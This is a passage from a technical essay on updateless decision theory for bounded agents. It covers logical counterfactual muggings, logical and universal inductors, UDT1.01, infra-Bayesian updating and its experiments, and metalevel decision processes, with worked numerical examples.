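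Now suppose the agent selects its program at step 100. It doesn't yet know what the predictor will do, but it knows that the predictor has time to repeat those 100 steps, see which program they select, and respond to it. The program "leave the $1,000, regardless of P_n" therefore scores about $1,000,000, and "take both boxes" scores about $1,000. The agent selects the first program and gets the million.

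The agent can do slightly better with a program that leaves the $1,000 just over 95% of the time, which still meets the predictor's threshold. If the predictor instead filled the closed box in proportion to its confidence, the best program would always leave the $1,000. Taking both boxes one time in a hundred would gain an average of $10 but reduce the contents of the closed box by $10,000.

### When to stop the early calculation

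If the agent had waited until step 10,000 to select a program, it would already have known what the predictor did and would have taken both boxes. In the mugging, it has to select a program before the inductor can predict the digit. The latest step at which it can select therefore differs between problems, and Demski offers no principle for choosing f. He called the method "a dirty trick", although he thought it solved more problems than any other trick known at the time.

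An agent sometimes has to select its policy very early. In one of Demski's examples, someone designs an agent to plant flowers and runs its program only after checking that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. For this preference to affect its choice, the agent has to select its policy before it knows that it exists. If its initial information includes sense data or facts about its own program, it may be too late to do this even in its earliest state.

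A smaller f(n) covers more of these cases, but the agent then relies on less developed beliefs. One commenter suggested using a still earlier state, after f(f(n)) steps, to decide how to use the state after f(n) steps. This could help in particular cases, but the first decision then depends on even worse beliefs, and someone still has to choose f.

Some problems also persist under every choice of f. In *Troll Bridge*, a troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses it as an experiment. Demski sketches a proof, based on Löb's theorem, that the agent eventually concludes that crossing is a bad idea and stops crossing except as an experiment. A slower f delays this but does not prevent it.

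*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017), an earlier essay by Demski, avoids choosing a stopping time by scoring policies over a sequence of similar problems. Suppose the predictor offers ten muggings, one for each of the first ten decimal digits of π, 1415926535. Seven are odd and three are even. An agent that knows all ten digits can still calculate that always paying earns an average of (3 × 10,000 − 7 × 100) / 10 = 2,930 per mugging. But the choice of sequence is also arbitrary. If the sequence included only the odd digits, the same policy would lose 100 per mugging, although the agent would face the same request each time.

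### Looking for a prior to return to

In the coin version, an updateless agent can return to its credences before the toss. Garrabrant points out that a logical inductor has no such prior, because it doesn't get its later prices by conditionalizing its earlier ones. Researchers tried to supply a prior with *universal inductors*, which are logical inductors that receive no theorems and whose prices always form a coherent probability distribution. Conditionalizing a universal inductor on the theorems of arithmetic produces a logical inductor for arithmetic, so its prices before conditionalizing look like a prior formed without any knowledge of arithmetic.

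This construction fails because the prior can already predict the digits of π. A powerful universal inductor gives higher probabilities to simpler patterns. A short program can generate the digits of π, while a sequence that matches π for a million digits and then departs from it takes longer to describe. Given enough of the initial digits, the inductor therefore predicts distant ones correctly, even without axioms of arithmetic. It represents uncertainty about which mathematical theory is true, whereas the mugging requires uncertainty about the result of a calculation.

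*Doubts about Updatelessness* works out what an agent with a universal inductor would do in the mugging. If the digit is odd, the agent knows this and adopts a policy of refusing to pay. If the digit is even, it adopts a policy of paying, which costs it almost nothing because it doesn't expect anyone to ask for the money. The predictor then gives it 10,000. This is better than always paying, but the result depends on how the predictor determines what the agent would do if the digit were odd.

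### What the agent would have believed

When the predictor uses a coin, it can show tails to a copy of the agent and see whether the copy pays. If it instead uses a digit of π that is even, it has to work out what the agent would do on finding that the digit is odd, and it is unclear what else the agent would then believe.

Some traders in a universal inductor calculate π with standard algorithms, and some use algorithms that nobody has invented yet. Others work on encrypted data, estimate the digits by random sampling, or check their own work and report an error if someone changes a step. To change a digit of π consistently, the predictor would have to alter all these calculations, then everything connected with them, and eventually the whole of mathematics.

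The predictor could instead alter only the most obvious calculations of π. Its prediction would then depend on details of how the agent thinks. Suppose the digit is even, and two agents have the same belief policy, which is to pay if confident that the digit is even and refuse if confident that it is odd. The predictor simulates both agents and alters the calculations it finds. In the first simulation, the most influential traders calculate π in disguised ways that the predictor misses, so the simulated agent still believes the digit is even and pays. In the second, the predictor alters the influential traders' calculations, so the simulated agent believes the digit is odd and refuses. The first real agent gets 10,000 and the second gets nothing, although their policies are identical.

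*Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that this problem is unfair, and compares the predictor's changes to tampering with the agent's prior. The problem also shows why belief policies in general are difficult to score. To score a policy in the mugging, the evaluator needs to know which belief state the agent would be in if the digit were odd. If the digit is in fact even, there may be no answer.

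An early scoring state can assign credences to both cases because it doesn't identify which one is impossible, but these credences may not make sense together. According to *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, a prior that is ignorant of logic can't stay coherent when conditionalized on arbitrary assumptions, because some sets of assumptions can't all be true. A comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* cites a 2023 draft report by Martín Soto that describes an apparent metaphysical impossibility in being updateless about logic.

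*Doubts about Updatelessness* also suggests a less arbitrary way to choose the scoring state. Suppose the agent faces a mugging based on a random bit. If the bit is 0, the agent can pay 1. If the bit is 1, the agent receives 2, provided the predictor expects it to pay when the bit is 0. Before choosing a policy, the agent can look at a second bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the first 75% of the time.

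If the agent doesn't look, paying is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it looks and sees a 1, paying is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 1.25. If it sees a 0, paying is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25, so it should refuse. Looking first and paying only after a 1 is worth 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625, more than the 0.5 from paying without looking. This assumes the predictor leaves the second bit unchanged when it asks what the agent would do if the first bit were 0. If the predictor sets the second bit to 0 as well, the agent should choose its policy before looking.

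The agent should therefore learn everything the predictor holds fixed before selecting its policy. In the mugging with π, it could use any mathematics that the predictor holds fixed. This rule requires the agent to care only about the calculation the predictor is running, not about impossible worlds. But the agent has to know how the predictor works, and it may need a different scoring state for each predictor.

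### Trusting a program the agent does not understand

Even with a suitable scoring state, a bounded agent has trouble writing the policy at the start, as Garrabrant explains in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017). An agent with unlimited reasoning is as capable at the start as it will ever be. It can choose an action for every possible observation, and its later selves can follow the policy without thinking. A bounded agent becomes more capable as it works out more logic. It can't initially store a policy that covers everything it might later work out, so it has to choose a complicated program that will select its actions.

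The early agent is then relying on something more powerful than itself that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant calls this a problem of *robust delegation*, and compares it to the problem a person faces when they want a more capable AI system to carry out their wishes. If the agent's earlier and later selves are never to disagree about what to do, both must follow the same standard. That standard must be simple enough for the early agent to follow, and the later, more powerful agent must still act on the early agent's behalf.

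Demski's method has this problem because it selects programs by their estimated results. The early agent doesn't need to know why a program does well, and it has no other check if its estimate is wrong. Demski would prefer programs whose structure makes them easier to understand. He also notes that once the agent has selected a program, it can't use later thinking to choose a better one unless the program provides for this.

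### Soto's objections

Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that no general method can combine the advantages of early and late scoring states. If an agent lets its action depend on some information, it can respond better to its circumstances, but other agents may be able to exploit that dependence. The agent has to decide which risk to take before it uses the information, and agents with different priors will decide differently.

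The game of Chicken shows how this can go wrong. Each of two players can press on or yield. If only one presses on, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both yield, each gets 5, and if both press on, each loses 100. A player who waits to see what the other does can always avoid losing 100. But an opponent who expects this will commit to pressing on and get 10. Each player therefore has a reason to commit before learning anything about the other, or even thinking about what the other might do.

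Suppose each player is initially 97% confident that the other will yield. Pressing on is then worth 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7, and yielding is worth 0.97 × 5 = 4.85. Both players commit to pressing on, which is the best policy by their own initial credences, and both lose 100.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop functional decision theory, replied that updateless agents have no need to avoid information, because they can learn anything and then respond as their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said he had exaggerated in describing such agents as scared of learning. But he objects that past selves with different priors want different responses, which may conflict. He also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem, because a more intelligent player can find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to take advantage of an equally intelligent opponent.

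Another reply is that a good prior would already account for such dangers. In the discussion *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, Soto answers that every prior has to end somewhere, and he thinks it will end well before it contains enough information for an agent to commit to something forever.

A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposed updating on calculations but not on observations. An agent that follows this rule pays in the mugging decided by a coin flip but refuses in the one decided by a digit of π. It never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still does well in many problems like Newcomb's. The commenter accepts the loss in muggings based on mathematics, which seem unlikely to be common.

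Soto objects that there is no sharp line between logical and empirical information, and that other agents may not follow the same rule. The commenter replies that the line is clear enough for an agent with a fixed prior and a known channel for observations, since everything else it learns comes from its own calculations. This definition is workable, but it oddly makes the agent's choice depend on how it learned the digit of π. An agent that calculates the digit updates on it and refuses to pay, while an agent that reads the same digit on a screen counts it as an observation and pays.

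### Partial updating and bargaining

Researchers have also looked for rules that let the scoring state change gradually. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an index page that Demski last edited in May 2026, describes an approach that lets the agent's probabilities change somewhat without fully updating on evidence. It lists three essays, from 2023, 2024 and 2025. In the first, by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author, the agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of a new possibility or changes its view of what a reasonable prior is.

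In the 2024 essay, Demski considers a rule under which the scoring state lags behind the agent's current beliefs but eventually includes any given piece of information. Suppose the agent faces the weekly mugging with a digit of π and calculates it in week 10. If the agent scores policies in week t with its beliefs from week t/10, it keeps paying through week 99. It loses 9,900 in total if the digit is odd and gains 990,000 if the digit is even. An agent that stopped in week 10 would have paid only nine times. Under the original 50/50 credences, the slower agent's policy is worth 490,050 and the faster agent's is worth 44,550.

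Demski sees this lag as a way to get some of the benefits of both earlier and later beliefs. Soto replies that an agent can get one benefit in some cases and the other in different cases, but still can't get both in the same case. These positions are compatible, since the lag limits how much the agent can lose to an early mistake, but someone still has to choose its length. UDT1.01 is a different rule for deciding when an agent should defer to its earlier beliefs.

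*Geometric UDT* (2025), also by Demski, changes the weights of the hypotheses in the scoring state. In its main example, an agent is equally unsure whether its makers value puppies or rainbows, and will soon find out. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. Anything else is worth 0. The best policy is to wait and make whichever they value, so its expected value is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95.

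Suppose the makers also care about what the agent would have done if they had valued the other thing. If they value rainbows, a policy of always making rainbows is worth 200 to them, so its expected value is 100. A policy of making whichever they value still has an expected value of 95. An updateless agent therefore makes rainbows even after learning that its makers value puppies.

Demski's solution treats the two hypotheses as parties to a bargain. If they don't agree, each gets what an updating agent would give it, which is 90 for puppies and 100 for rainbows. The agent looks for policies that give both more than this, and chooses the one with the highest product of the two gains. No such policy exists in this example, so the agent makes puppies or rainbows, whichever its makers value. It would be equally willing to do this if it used ordinary expected utility with a credence of about 53%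 in puppies instead of 50%. Demski calls such an adjusted prior "fair", in contrast to the agent's "honest" one.

A commenter objected that if the makers care equally about both cases, the agent should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that this would be right if the 50/50 split described the makers' preferences, but it describes the agent's uncertainty about them. A universe full of rainbows would be a catastrophe for makers who value puppies.

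We can apply the same method to the mugging with π, with "odd" and "even" as the two hypotheses and refusal as the outcome if there is no agreement. In a single mugging, paying loses 100 under the "odd" hypothesis and gains nothing, so the agent refuses. Now suppose there are two muggings, one that charges the agent if the digit is odd and one if it is even. Paying in both is worth 10,000 − 100 = 9,900 under either hypothesis, so the agent pays. The method stops working if two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite orders, because no policy can then benefit both. Demski expects this to happen often if the agent considers a very wide range of hypotheses.

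Wyeth's alternative is to choose policies using everything the agent currently knows. The agent would then pay in any mugging it had planned for before it learned the digit, and refuse if it already knew the digit when it made the plan. This avoids reconstructing an earlier state of ignorance. However, Wyeth points out that if the agent can rewrite itself from the moment it is created, it may commit to a policy when it knows almost nothing.

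## Planning for some inputs and reacting to the rest

Even after an agent has chosen which beliefs to use when scoring its policies, it can't compare every belief policy, because there are far too many. It also can't plan a response to everything it will work out along the way. It has to plan for some inputs and react to the others as they come.

### The size of the table

Suppose an agent receives ten observations, each a 0 or a 1, and then chooses between two actions. It can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different histories, so an observation policy is a table with 1,024 rows, which would fill about twenty pages.

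Suppose the policy's input is a belief list with ten sentences, and the agent rounds each credence to one of eleven levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. There are 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, possible lists, and the table needs a row for each. With two actions, there are about 2 to the power of 26 billion possible tables, a number with about 7.8 billion digits.

A computer could store any one of these tables, since each row takes one bit and 26 billion bits is about 3 gigabytes. But ten sentences are hardly enough for one chess position. With 100 sentences, the table has about 10¹⁰⁴ rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A logical inductor's credences can also be any rational number, and it keeps adding sentences to its list.

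The agent could write a short program instead, such as "repair the machine if the probability of a fault is above 0.3". This solves the storage problem, but the agent still has to find a good program, and it can't do this one row at a time if somebody predicts the whole policy. A predictor could reward one table and punish all others, and an agent that didn't know which table was rewarded would have to search through all of them.

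### Why planning runs out

Suppose an agent will receive an offer and estimate how much it would gain by accepting. The estimate is a whole number from −5 to 5, so a plan for responding to it has eleven rows, one for each possible estimate. An agent that tends to overrate offers should perhaps decline when the estimate is only 1, even though the obvious plan is to accept whenever the estimate is positive. To fill in each row well, the agent has to judge how offers with that estimate actually turn out.

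That makes eleven further estimates. The agent would have written a different plan if they had come out differently, so it has reacted to eleven numbers without a plan for them. It could try to plan for these too, but if each can take eleven values, the new table needs 11¹¹ rows, or about 285 billion, one for each combination. Filling in those rows takes more estimates, and the agent has no planned response to those either.

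In *UDT1.01* (2024), the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor sees this regress as the fundamental obstacle to being updateless about mathematics. To choose a good policy, an agent needs to know what would happen if it followed that policy. Finding this out takes calculation, and the results affect its choice just as observations do.

A general rule such as "accept if the estimate is positive" covers every estimate, but it stops the regress only for an agent that never asks whether the rule is a good one. An agent that prefers this rule to "accept if the estimate is above 1" must have some reason, and that reason is another estimate. Putting all the relevant information in the agent's prior doesn't help either. A prior rich enough to describe complicated environments, including how they respond to the agent's own policy, takes a lot of computation to use, and the agent has no planned response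 to the results of that computation.

### Two trees of observations

Diffractor therefore divides inputs into two kinds. A *planned observation* is one the agent fixed a response to in advance, and an *unplanned observation* is one where it didn't or couldn't. Diffractor calls the first kind "plannable". Suppose an agent runs a logical inductor for a while, uses its prices to write a table of responses to the environment, and then follows the table. Its observations of the environment are planned, but the prices it used to write the table are unplanned.

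The planned observations form a tree that starts from the empty history and splits at each step into one branch per possible observation. With ten binary observations, the tree ends in 1,024 histories.

A second, much larger tree also includes what the agent believes at each step. Each path through it alternates between belief states and observations, starting with a belief state. If there are 26 billion possible belief states, each step multiplies the number of paths by about 52 billion. After ten steps there are roughly 10¹⁰⁷ paths, and each of the 1,024 histories in the small tree corresponds to a very large number of them.

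A *narrow policy* is an observation policy that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every history in the small tree. A *broad policy* is an algorithm that also takes the unplanned observations as input, so it is a belief policy. Diffractor then adds a rule that assigns each history a broad policy, or a probability distribution over several. The agent can plan this rule in advance because the rule has only one entry for each history in the small tree. Once the agent reaches a history, it runs the assigned algorithm on whatever it believes by then.

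A broad policy looks random to the agent at an earlier time. In the parity bet, before the agent starts to calculate, it assigns probability 0.3 to betting on even, 0.3 to betting on odd, and 0.4 to declining. Writing this as a narrow policy gives a single entry with those three probabilities.

But choosing at random with those probabilities is worth nothing. Under the broad policy, the agent bets on "even" when the digit is even, and the narrow description omits this connection. So to judge its later self's choices, an earlier self needs beliefs about how those choices will vary with the facts, as well as how often each will occur.

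### What UDT1.01 is meant to achieve

Updateless decision theory has two standard versions. In the original, now called UDT1.0, the agent makes an observation and then picks the action for that observation with the highest expected utility under its prior. In UDT1.1, it picks a whole policy at the start and then follows it. UDT1.0 can fail when choices in different situations need to match, as when the agent with the red and green buttons ends up with $5 instead of $10. UDT1.1 avoids this, but the agent has to compare every policy, and with ten binary observations and two actions there are more than 10³⁰⁰.

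UDT1.01 is Diffractor's attempt at something a bounded agent could run. It is itself a broad policy, and the claim for it concerns small changes to the agent's plan. Take any rule π that assigns broad policies to histories, any history h, and any rival broad policy A. Let V be expected utility. Then, for a small enough share ε,

V[(1 − ε)π(h) + ε × UDT1.01] ≥ V[(1 − ε)π(h) + ε × A],

with the rest of π unchanged. If the agent is going to replace a little of what it does at h with something else, no replacement is better than UDT1.01. Diffractor compares this to a meal for which the best small improvement is always to replace a bit of it with salt, however much salt it already contains. The best meal would then be a block of salt.

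The comparison works because the claim holds for every starting rule. If an agent gradually replaces its plan at h with UDT1.01, each step is at least as good as leaving the plan as it is, so the agent never expects to do worse by replacing the plan completely.

UDT1.01 mostly works by asking, at each history, which action the agent would gain most by choosing slightly more often. Diffractor illustrates this method with the *Surprise Game*. An agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the monster is prepared with the same probability p that the agent fights. The expected reward is

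0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

which is highest at p = 0.25, where it is 0.5625. Always playing safe is worth 0.5, and always fighting is worth 0.

The agent's belief about p, the probability that it fights, is an observation it did not plan for. A slightly higher p would raise the expected reward if p is below 0.25 and lower it if p is above 0.25, so the agent fights in the first case and plays safe in the second. Each choice is all-or-nothing, even though it rests on a tiny improvement, but the choices average out over many plays if a logical inductor predicts them. If the price of "the agent will fight" stayed at 0.1, the agent would fight every time and traders would profit by buying. If it stayed at 0.6, the agent would never fight and traders would profit by selling. The price therefore settles close to 0.25, moving slightly above and below it, and the agent fights about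 a quarter of the time without tossing a coin.

This method finds a policy that no small change can improve. In other problems, such a policy might not be the best overall, but Diffractor expects the method to do well in practice because a policy can change in so many directions.

Diffractor also sets a minimum standard for any such algorithm. An agent that thinks before acting might do worse than the best broad policy. But it should never do worse than a fixed action it could have committed to without thinking, because then it would have reason to regret being able to think.

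### Whose beliefs to use

In the standard problems, there is a fact about how the agent's actions affect what happens, and its earlier and later selves all agree on it. A bounded agent has to work out what those effects are, so its selves can disagree about them and act against each other. The agent gains from waiting because it can choose later with more information, but it can also lose if others respond to its commitments.

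Rather than choose one scoring state for everything, UDT1.01 divides the effects of an action into four kinds and uses different beliefs for each.

| Effect of the action | Example | Beliefs used to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| On the agent's future | Repairing a machine prevents a breakdown | The agent's current beliefs |
| On the agent's past | A driver rescues a stranded traveller only after predicting that the traveller will pay her later | Those of the past self whose prospects depend on the prediction |
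| On courses of events that didn't happen | Paying in a counterfactual mugging | Those of the latest self that didn't yet know which way things would go |
| Correction for the power of early commitments | An opponent can see a promise but can't predict a later choice | Those of the past self that expected the later self to overlook this |

Diffractor didn't plan the fourth kind of correction, but found it while working out the mathematics. An opponent with little computing power may respond to a simple commitment now, but be unable to work out what a more sophisticated agent will do later. The agent's earlier self can then expect its later self to misjudge the value of an action, and the correction adjusts for that mistake.

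For the first three kinds, the rule is to use the most recent self that had an opinion about the effect and could still have made a commitment about it. Diffractor considers four alternatives. The agent can't use its future beliefs because it doesn't have them yet. It can't use the beliefs it would have had if things had gone differently, because there may be no fact about what it would believe if π had other digits. That other self also could never have bound it to anything. A later past self would already know how things turned out and see no reason to pay. An earlier one would prefer to wait to commit until it knew more.

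In a mugging with a digit of π, the agent therefore uses its beliefs from just before it learned the digit. Which beliefs those are is clear if it learns the digit all at once. If its credence that the digit is odd rises gradually from 0.5 to 0.9 and then 0.999, it is harder to say when it learned the digit. The choice of moment matters because paying is the better policy at 0.9 but not at 0.999.

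The agent doesn't treat its earlier self's wishes as binding. In the mugging with a fair coin, let c be the cost to the agent of handing over the money. By its beliefs before the toss, paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5c, so it should pay if c is below 10,000, and c is normally 100. But if the agent has since learned that it needs the money for a medicine worth 20,000 to it, the cost by its current beliefs exceeds the benefit by its earlier ones, and it keeps the money. Diffractor similarly says that a promise suited to saving a life need not hold when the world is at stake, though the agent should still look for a way to keep it without giving up much.

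A mistaken early self could still go on controlling the agent. To study this danger, Diffractor measures the *influence* of an action at one history on what happens at another. If switching the action after history h′ changes the probability of the next observation after h by 3 percentage points, the influence is 0.03. Roughly, concern for the start of the tree dominates a choice if the choice's influence there exceeds the probability of reaching the present history. If all 1,024 histories are equally likely, each has a probability of about 0.001, so an influence of 0.03 would dominate but one of 0.0001 would not.

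The worst case is an environment that rewards one exact policy and punishes any deviation, however late. Every choice then has a large influence on the start, and an agent that believes in such an environment may never feel free to depart from its first plan. Diffractor rules this out by considering only environments in which a change in the agent's probability of acting at one history always has the same effect elsewhere, whatever the rest of its policy is. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so the total influence on any one history is limited. If the total is at most 1, for example, no more than 33 histories can have an influence of 0.03. The agent might still defer to its early self for a long time if events take a course it considered very unlikely.

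### The infra-Bayesian update

UDT1.01's first three kinds of effect have a close parallel in *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Diffractor and the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy introduced in 2020. It is meant for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the whole world in detail, partly because the world contains the agents themselves. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, with no weights to show which is more likely. The agent scores each policy by its lowest expected utility across the set and chooses the policy with the highest score.

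An agent that plans for the worst case can change its mind for no good reason after an observation. Suppose it has no basis for assigning a probability to a drought, and a fair coin determines what it gets. After tails, it gets a crop worth 10 in a normal year and nothing in a drought. After heads, it gets no crop but can choose between 2 in cash and a contract that pays 8 in a drought and nothing in a normal year.

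Before the toss, a plan to take the cash is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 if the year is normal and 0.5 × 2 = 1 if there is a drought, so its worst case is 1. A plan to take the contract is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 in a normal year and 0.5 × 8 = 4 in a drought. Its worst case of 4 is better, so the agent plans to take the contract.

Now the coin lands heads. If the agent updates each distribution by Bayes' rule and considers only what can still happen, the cash is worth 2 in either case and the contract is worth 0 at worst, so the agent takes the cash, contrary to its plan.

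The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by keeping two extra numbers for each distribution. One, λ, is the probability of reaching the present situation. The other, b, is the part of the expected utility that comes from cases where the agent doesn't reach it. The agent then scores each action as λ × (expected utility from here on) + b.

| | λ | b | Cash | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 × 2 + 5 = 6 | 0.5 × 0 + 5 = 5 |
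| Drought | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 2 + 0 = 1 | 0.5 × 8 + 0 = 4 |
| Worst case | | | 1 | 4 |

The scores are the same as before the toss, so the agent takes the contract as planned. The full update also rescales the scores, which doesn't change their order. If the agent has only one distribution, λ and b are the same for every action, and it makes the same choice as an agent that uses Bayes' rule.

To calculate λ and b, the agent needs to know what its policy does in situations other than the present one, but not what it will do from now on. In terms of UDT1.01, the expected utility from now on covers effects on the agent's future, λ covers effects on whether it reached its present situation, and b covers effects on courses of events that didn't happen.

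The theory can also represent predictors by using an imaginary reward. In Newcomb's problem, the set contains one environment in which the predictor expects the agent to leave the $1,000 and another in which it expects the agent to take both boxes. If the agent acts against the prediction in an environment, that environment gives it an infinite reward. The worst case is therefore the environment with the correct prediction. In the worst case, leaving the $1,000 earns the agent $1,000,000 and taking both boxes earns it $1,000, so it leaves the $1,000.

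### Experiments with infra-Bayesian learners

Most work on infra-Bayesianism has been theoretical. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first implementation of infra-Bayesianism in a learning agent. Their agent repeatedly chooses between a few actions, and its choices don't affect its later options. They first confirmed that, with a single distribution, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian learner in four test environments.

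The infra-Bayesian agent then faces two levers, or "arms", each of which pays 1 or nothing. The first pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile process chooses both probabilities afresh at each step. The agent always pulls the second arm, which pays at least 0.4 on average. Its regret, or how much less it gets than the best choice would have given, is at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per step. An agent that always pulls the first arm can have a regret of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 per step.

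Each Bayesian agent in this comparison started out certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and some of those pairs make the first arm look better. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. The result therefore shows that a Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, not that any reasonable Bayesian agent would do worse. The infra-Bayesian agent also ignores its experience here, and would keep pulling the second arm even if the first had given better rewards a thousand times, because a hostile process could make the first arm worse once the agent switched.

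In a version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box held $10 or nothing and the other box held $1. If the predictor is right with probability α, always leaving the $1 is worth 10α, and always taking both boxes is worth 11(1 − α) + α = 11 − 10α. Leaving the $1 is better if α is above 0.55, and the agent switched to leaving it at that point. But the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start, so it had nothing to learn. An agent using evidential decision theory would also leave the $1 with an accurate predictor.

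In the most informative test, the agent had to learn which of two arms paid 70% of the time and which paid 30%. The better-paying arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000 in "risky" worlds, but not in "safe" ones. The infra-Bayesian agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm paid better, but assigned no probability to whether the world was safe or risky. The table gives the results for agents that always chose the arm with the highest current score.

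| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. A Bayesian agent with the wrong prior did little better when it explored by choosing partly at random, with a median regret of 595.2. When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to high regret. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to pulling it 99 times.

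These problems are all small enough for the agent to list its hypotheses and work out their consequences exactly. The experiments therefore test how an agent should act when it can't assign probabilities, but not how it should react to the results of its own unfinished calculations. Aryal and colleagues leave decisions with several steps and large sets of hypotheses to future work. They also note that the agent's total regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas a learner that gradually stopped making mistakes would do better.

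### Tracking only the effect on utility

The update uses one number, b, to summarise everything that happens elsewhere. Diffractor uses the same idea to shorten the list of effects that an earlier self has to track.

With |O| possible observations at each step and n steps, there are about |O|ⁿ histories. If the agent tracks how its action at each history affects what happens at every other history, it needs on the order of |O|ⁿ × |O|ⁿ = |O|²ⁿ numbers. If it tracks only how each future action affects its current expected utility, it needs on the order of |O|ⁿ. With ten binary observations, the second method needs about a thousand numbers instead of about a million, multiplied in both cases by the number of actions.

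A person might believe that being someone who keeps secrets generally helps, without being able to list the occasions when it does. They could have learned this from experience. Expected utility lets an agent use such a belief without working out the details behind it.

The reduction is large, but |O|ⁿ still grows exponentially. With 100 binary observations, the agent needs about 10³⁰ numbers instead of 10⁶⁰. It could get by with far fewer if it sorted similar histories into a manageable number of groups and kept one estimate per group, but Diffractor doesn't know a principled way to do this.

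### Putting questions to an earlier belief state

An agent can use its earlier self's beliefs only if that self had beliefs about the agent's current situation. A list written at the start can't cover every situation, so Diffractor proposes that the early belief state should instead be an algorithm that the later agent can query. The agent could query it about any history, and the algorithm would calculate for a while and return the credence the earlier self would have had.

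This could let the agent use later knowledge after all, because an algorithm with unlimited time can calculate the digit of π. Diffractor therefore limits the algorithm's thinking time to a fixed multiple of the length of the question. A question about the trillionth digit might get 12 seconds, and one about the quadrillionth digit 15 seconds, neither of which is enough to calculate the digit. An agent asked to pay in a mugging based on one of these digits therefore pays. If the mugging depends on whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent knows the answer as soon as it reads the number, so it refuses. If a predictor named a digit by counting aloud to its position, the question would be long enough to give the agent time to calculate the digit.

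This is a less arbitrary way to decide how much an early scoring state should know, because the limit adjusts to the problem, but somebody still has to choose the multiple. Diffractor suggests that an agent that needs a day to understand a situation might reasonably take a week to answer, and that a hundred years would be too long.

An ordinary logical inductor can't answer questions in this way. The price of one sentence can depend on the price of any other, so the inductor has to calculate each day's prices together, and each day's list covers only a limited number of sentences. Diffractor's modified inductor arranges sentences by length. A trader's bet on a sentence can depend only on the prices of sentences no longer than that one, and the trader carries any leftover money on to longer sentences. The inductor can then price a sentence by calculating only a finite number of other prices,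 and no trader can spend more than it has.

Even so, Diffractor could not get UDT1.01 to work with a logical inductor. Diffractor ran into a series of technical problems and suspects that any other method of forming early beliefs about later questions would run into the same ones. Diffractor also describes the assumptions behind UDT1.01's guarantee as worryingly strong and promised to discuss them later in the series. Diffractor planned ten parts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but the series index still listed only the first five in December 2025.

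## Treating further thinking as one of the actions

Nobody has run UDT1.01, but researchers have computed belief policies exactly for a narrower class of problems. In these problems nobody predicts the agent, and we can list in advance the calculations it might run, how much time or computation each one takes, and how likely each result is. At every moment the agent can run another calculation or stop and act, just as a chess player with a clock can keep thinking or make a move.

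### Metalevel decision processes

In 1968, Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed that an agent should pick its calculations by how much it expects them to improve its decision. Good later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that choose their calculations optimally before they act. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into a sequential decision problem in work published up to 1991. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gave it the form most later authors use. The paper distinguishes the *object-level* problem of choosing an act in the world from the *metalevel* problem of choosing what to calculate before acting.

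A *metalevel decision process* has four parts:

- A state is the sequence of results the agent has obtained so far. There is also an end state, which the agent enters when it stops.
- The options in each state are the calculations still available, and stopping.
- If the agent runs a calculation, it moves to the state that includes the result. The probability of each result is the agent's credence in it, given the earlier results.
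- Each calculation costs c. When the agent stops, it takes the act with the highest expected utility given its results, and receives that expected utility.

If N is the number of calculations the agent runs before stopping, and μᵢ is the expected utility of act i given the results at that point, the value of a policy is

E[maxᵢ μᵢ − cN].

A policy here maps each state to a calculation or to stopping. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) defines the states as beliefs, so the policy is explicitly a belief policy. It differs from other belief policies only in that some of its actions are internal to the agent.

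Hay and colleagues' version treats each result as a new piece of evidence, so it is formally the same as the smaller repair, which counts calculations as observations. The agent also conditionalizes on the results perfectly and without using any resources. It is therefore logically omniscient about everything except the calculations on the list, and could never be like the student who fills in a whole truth table without noticing what it implies.

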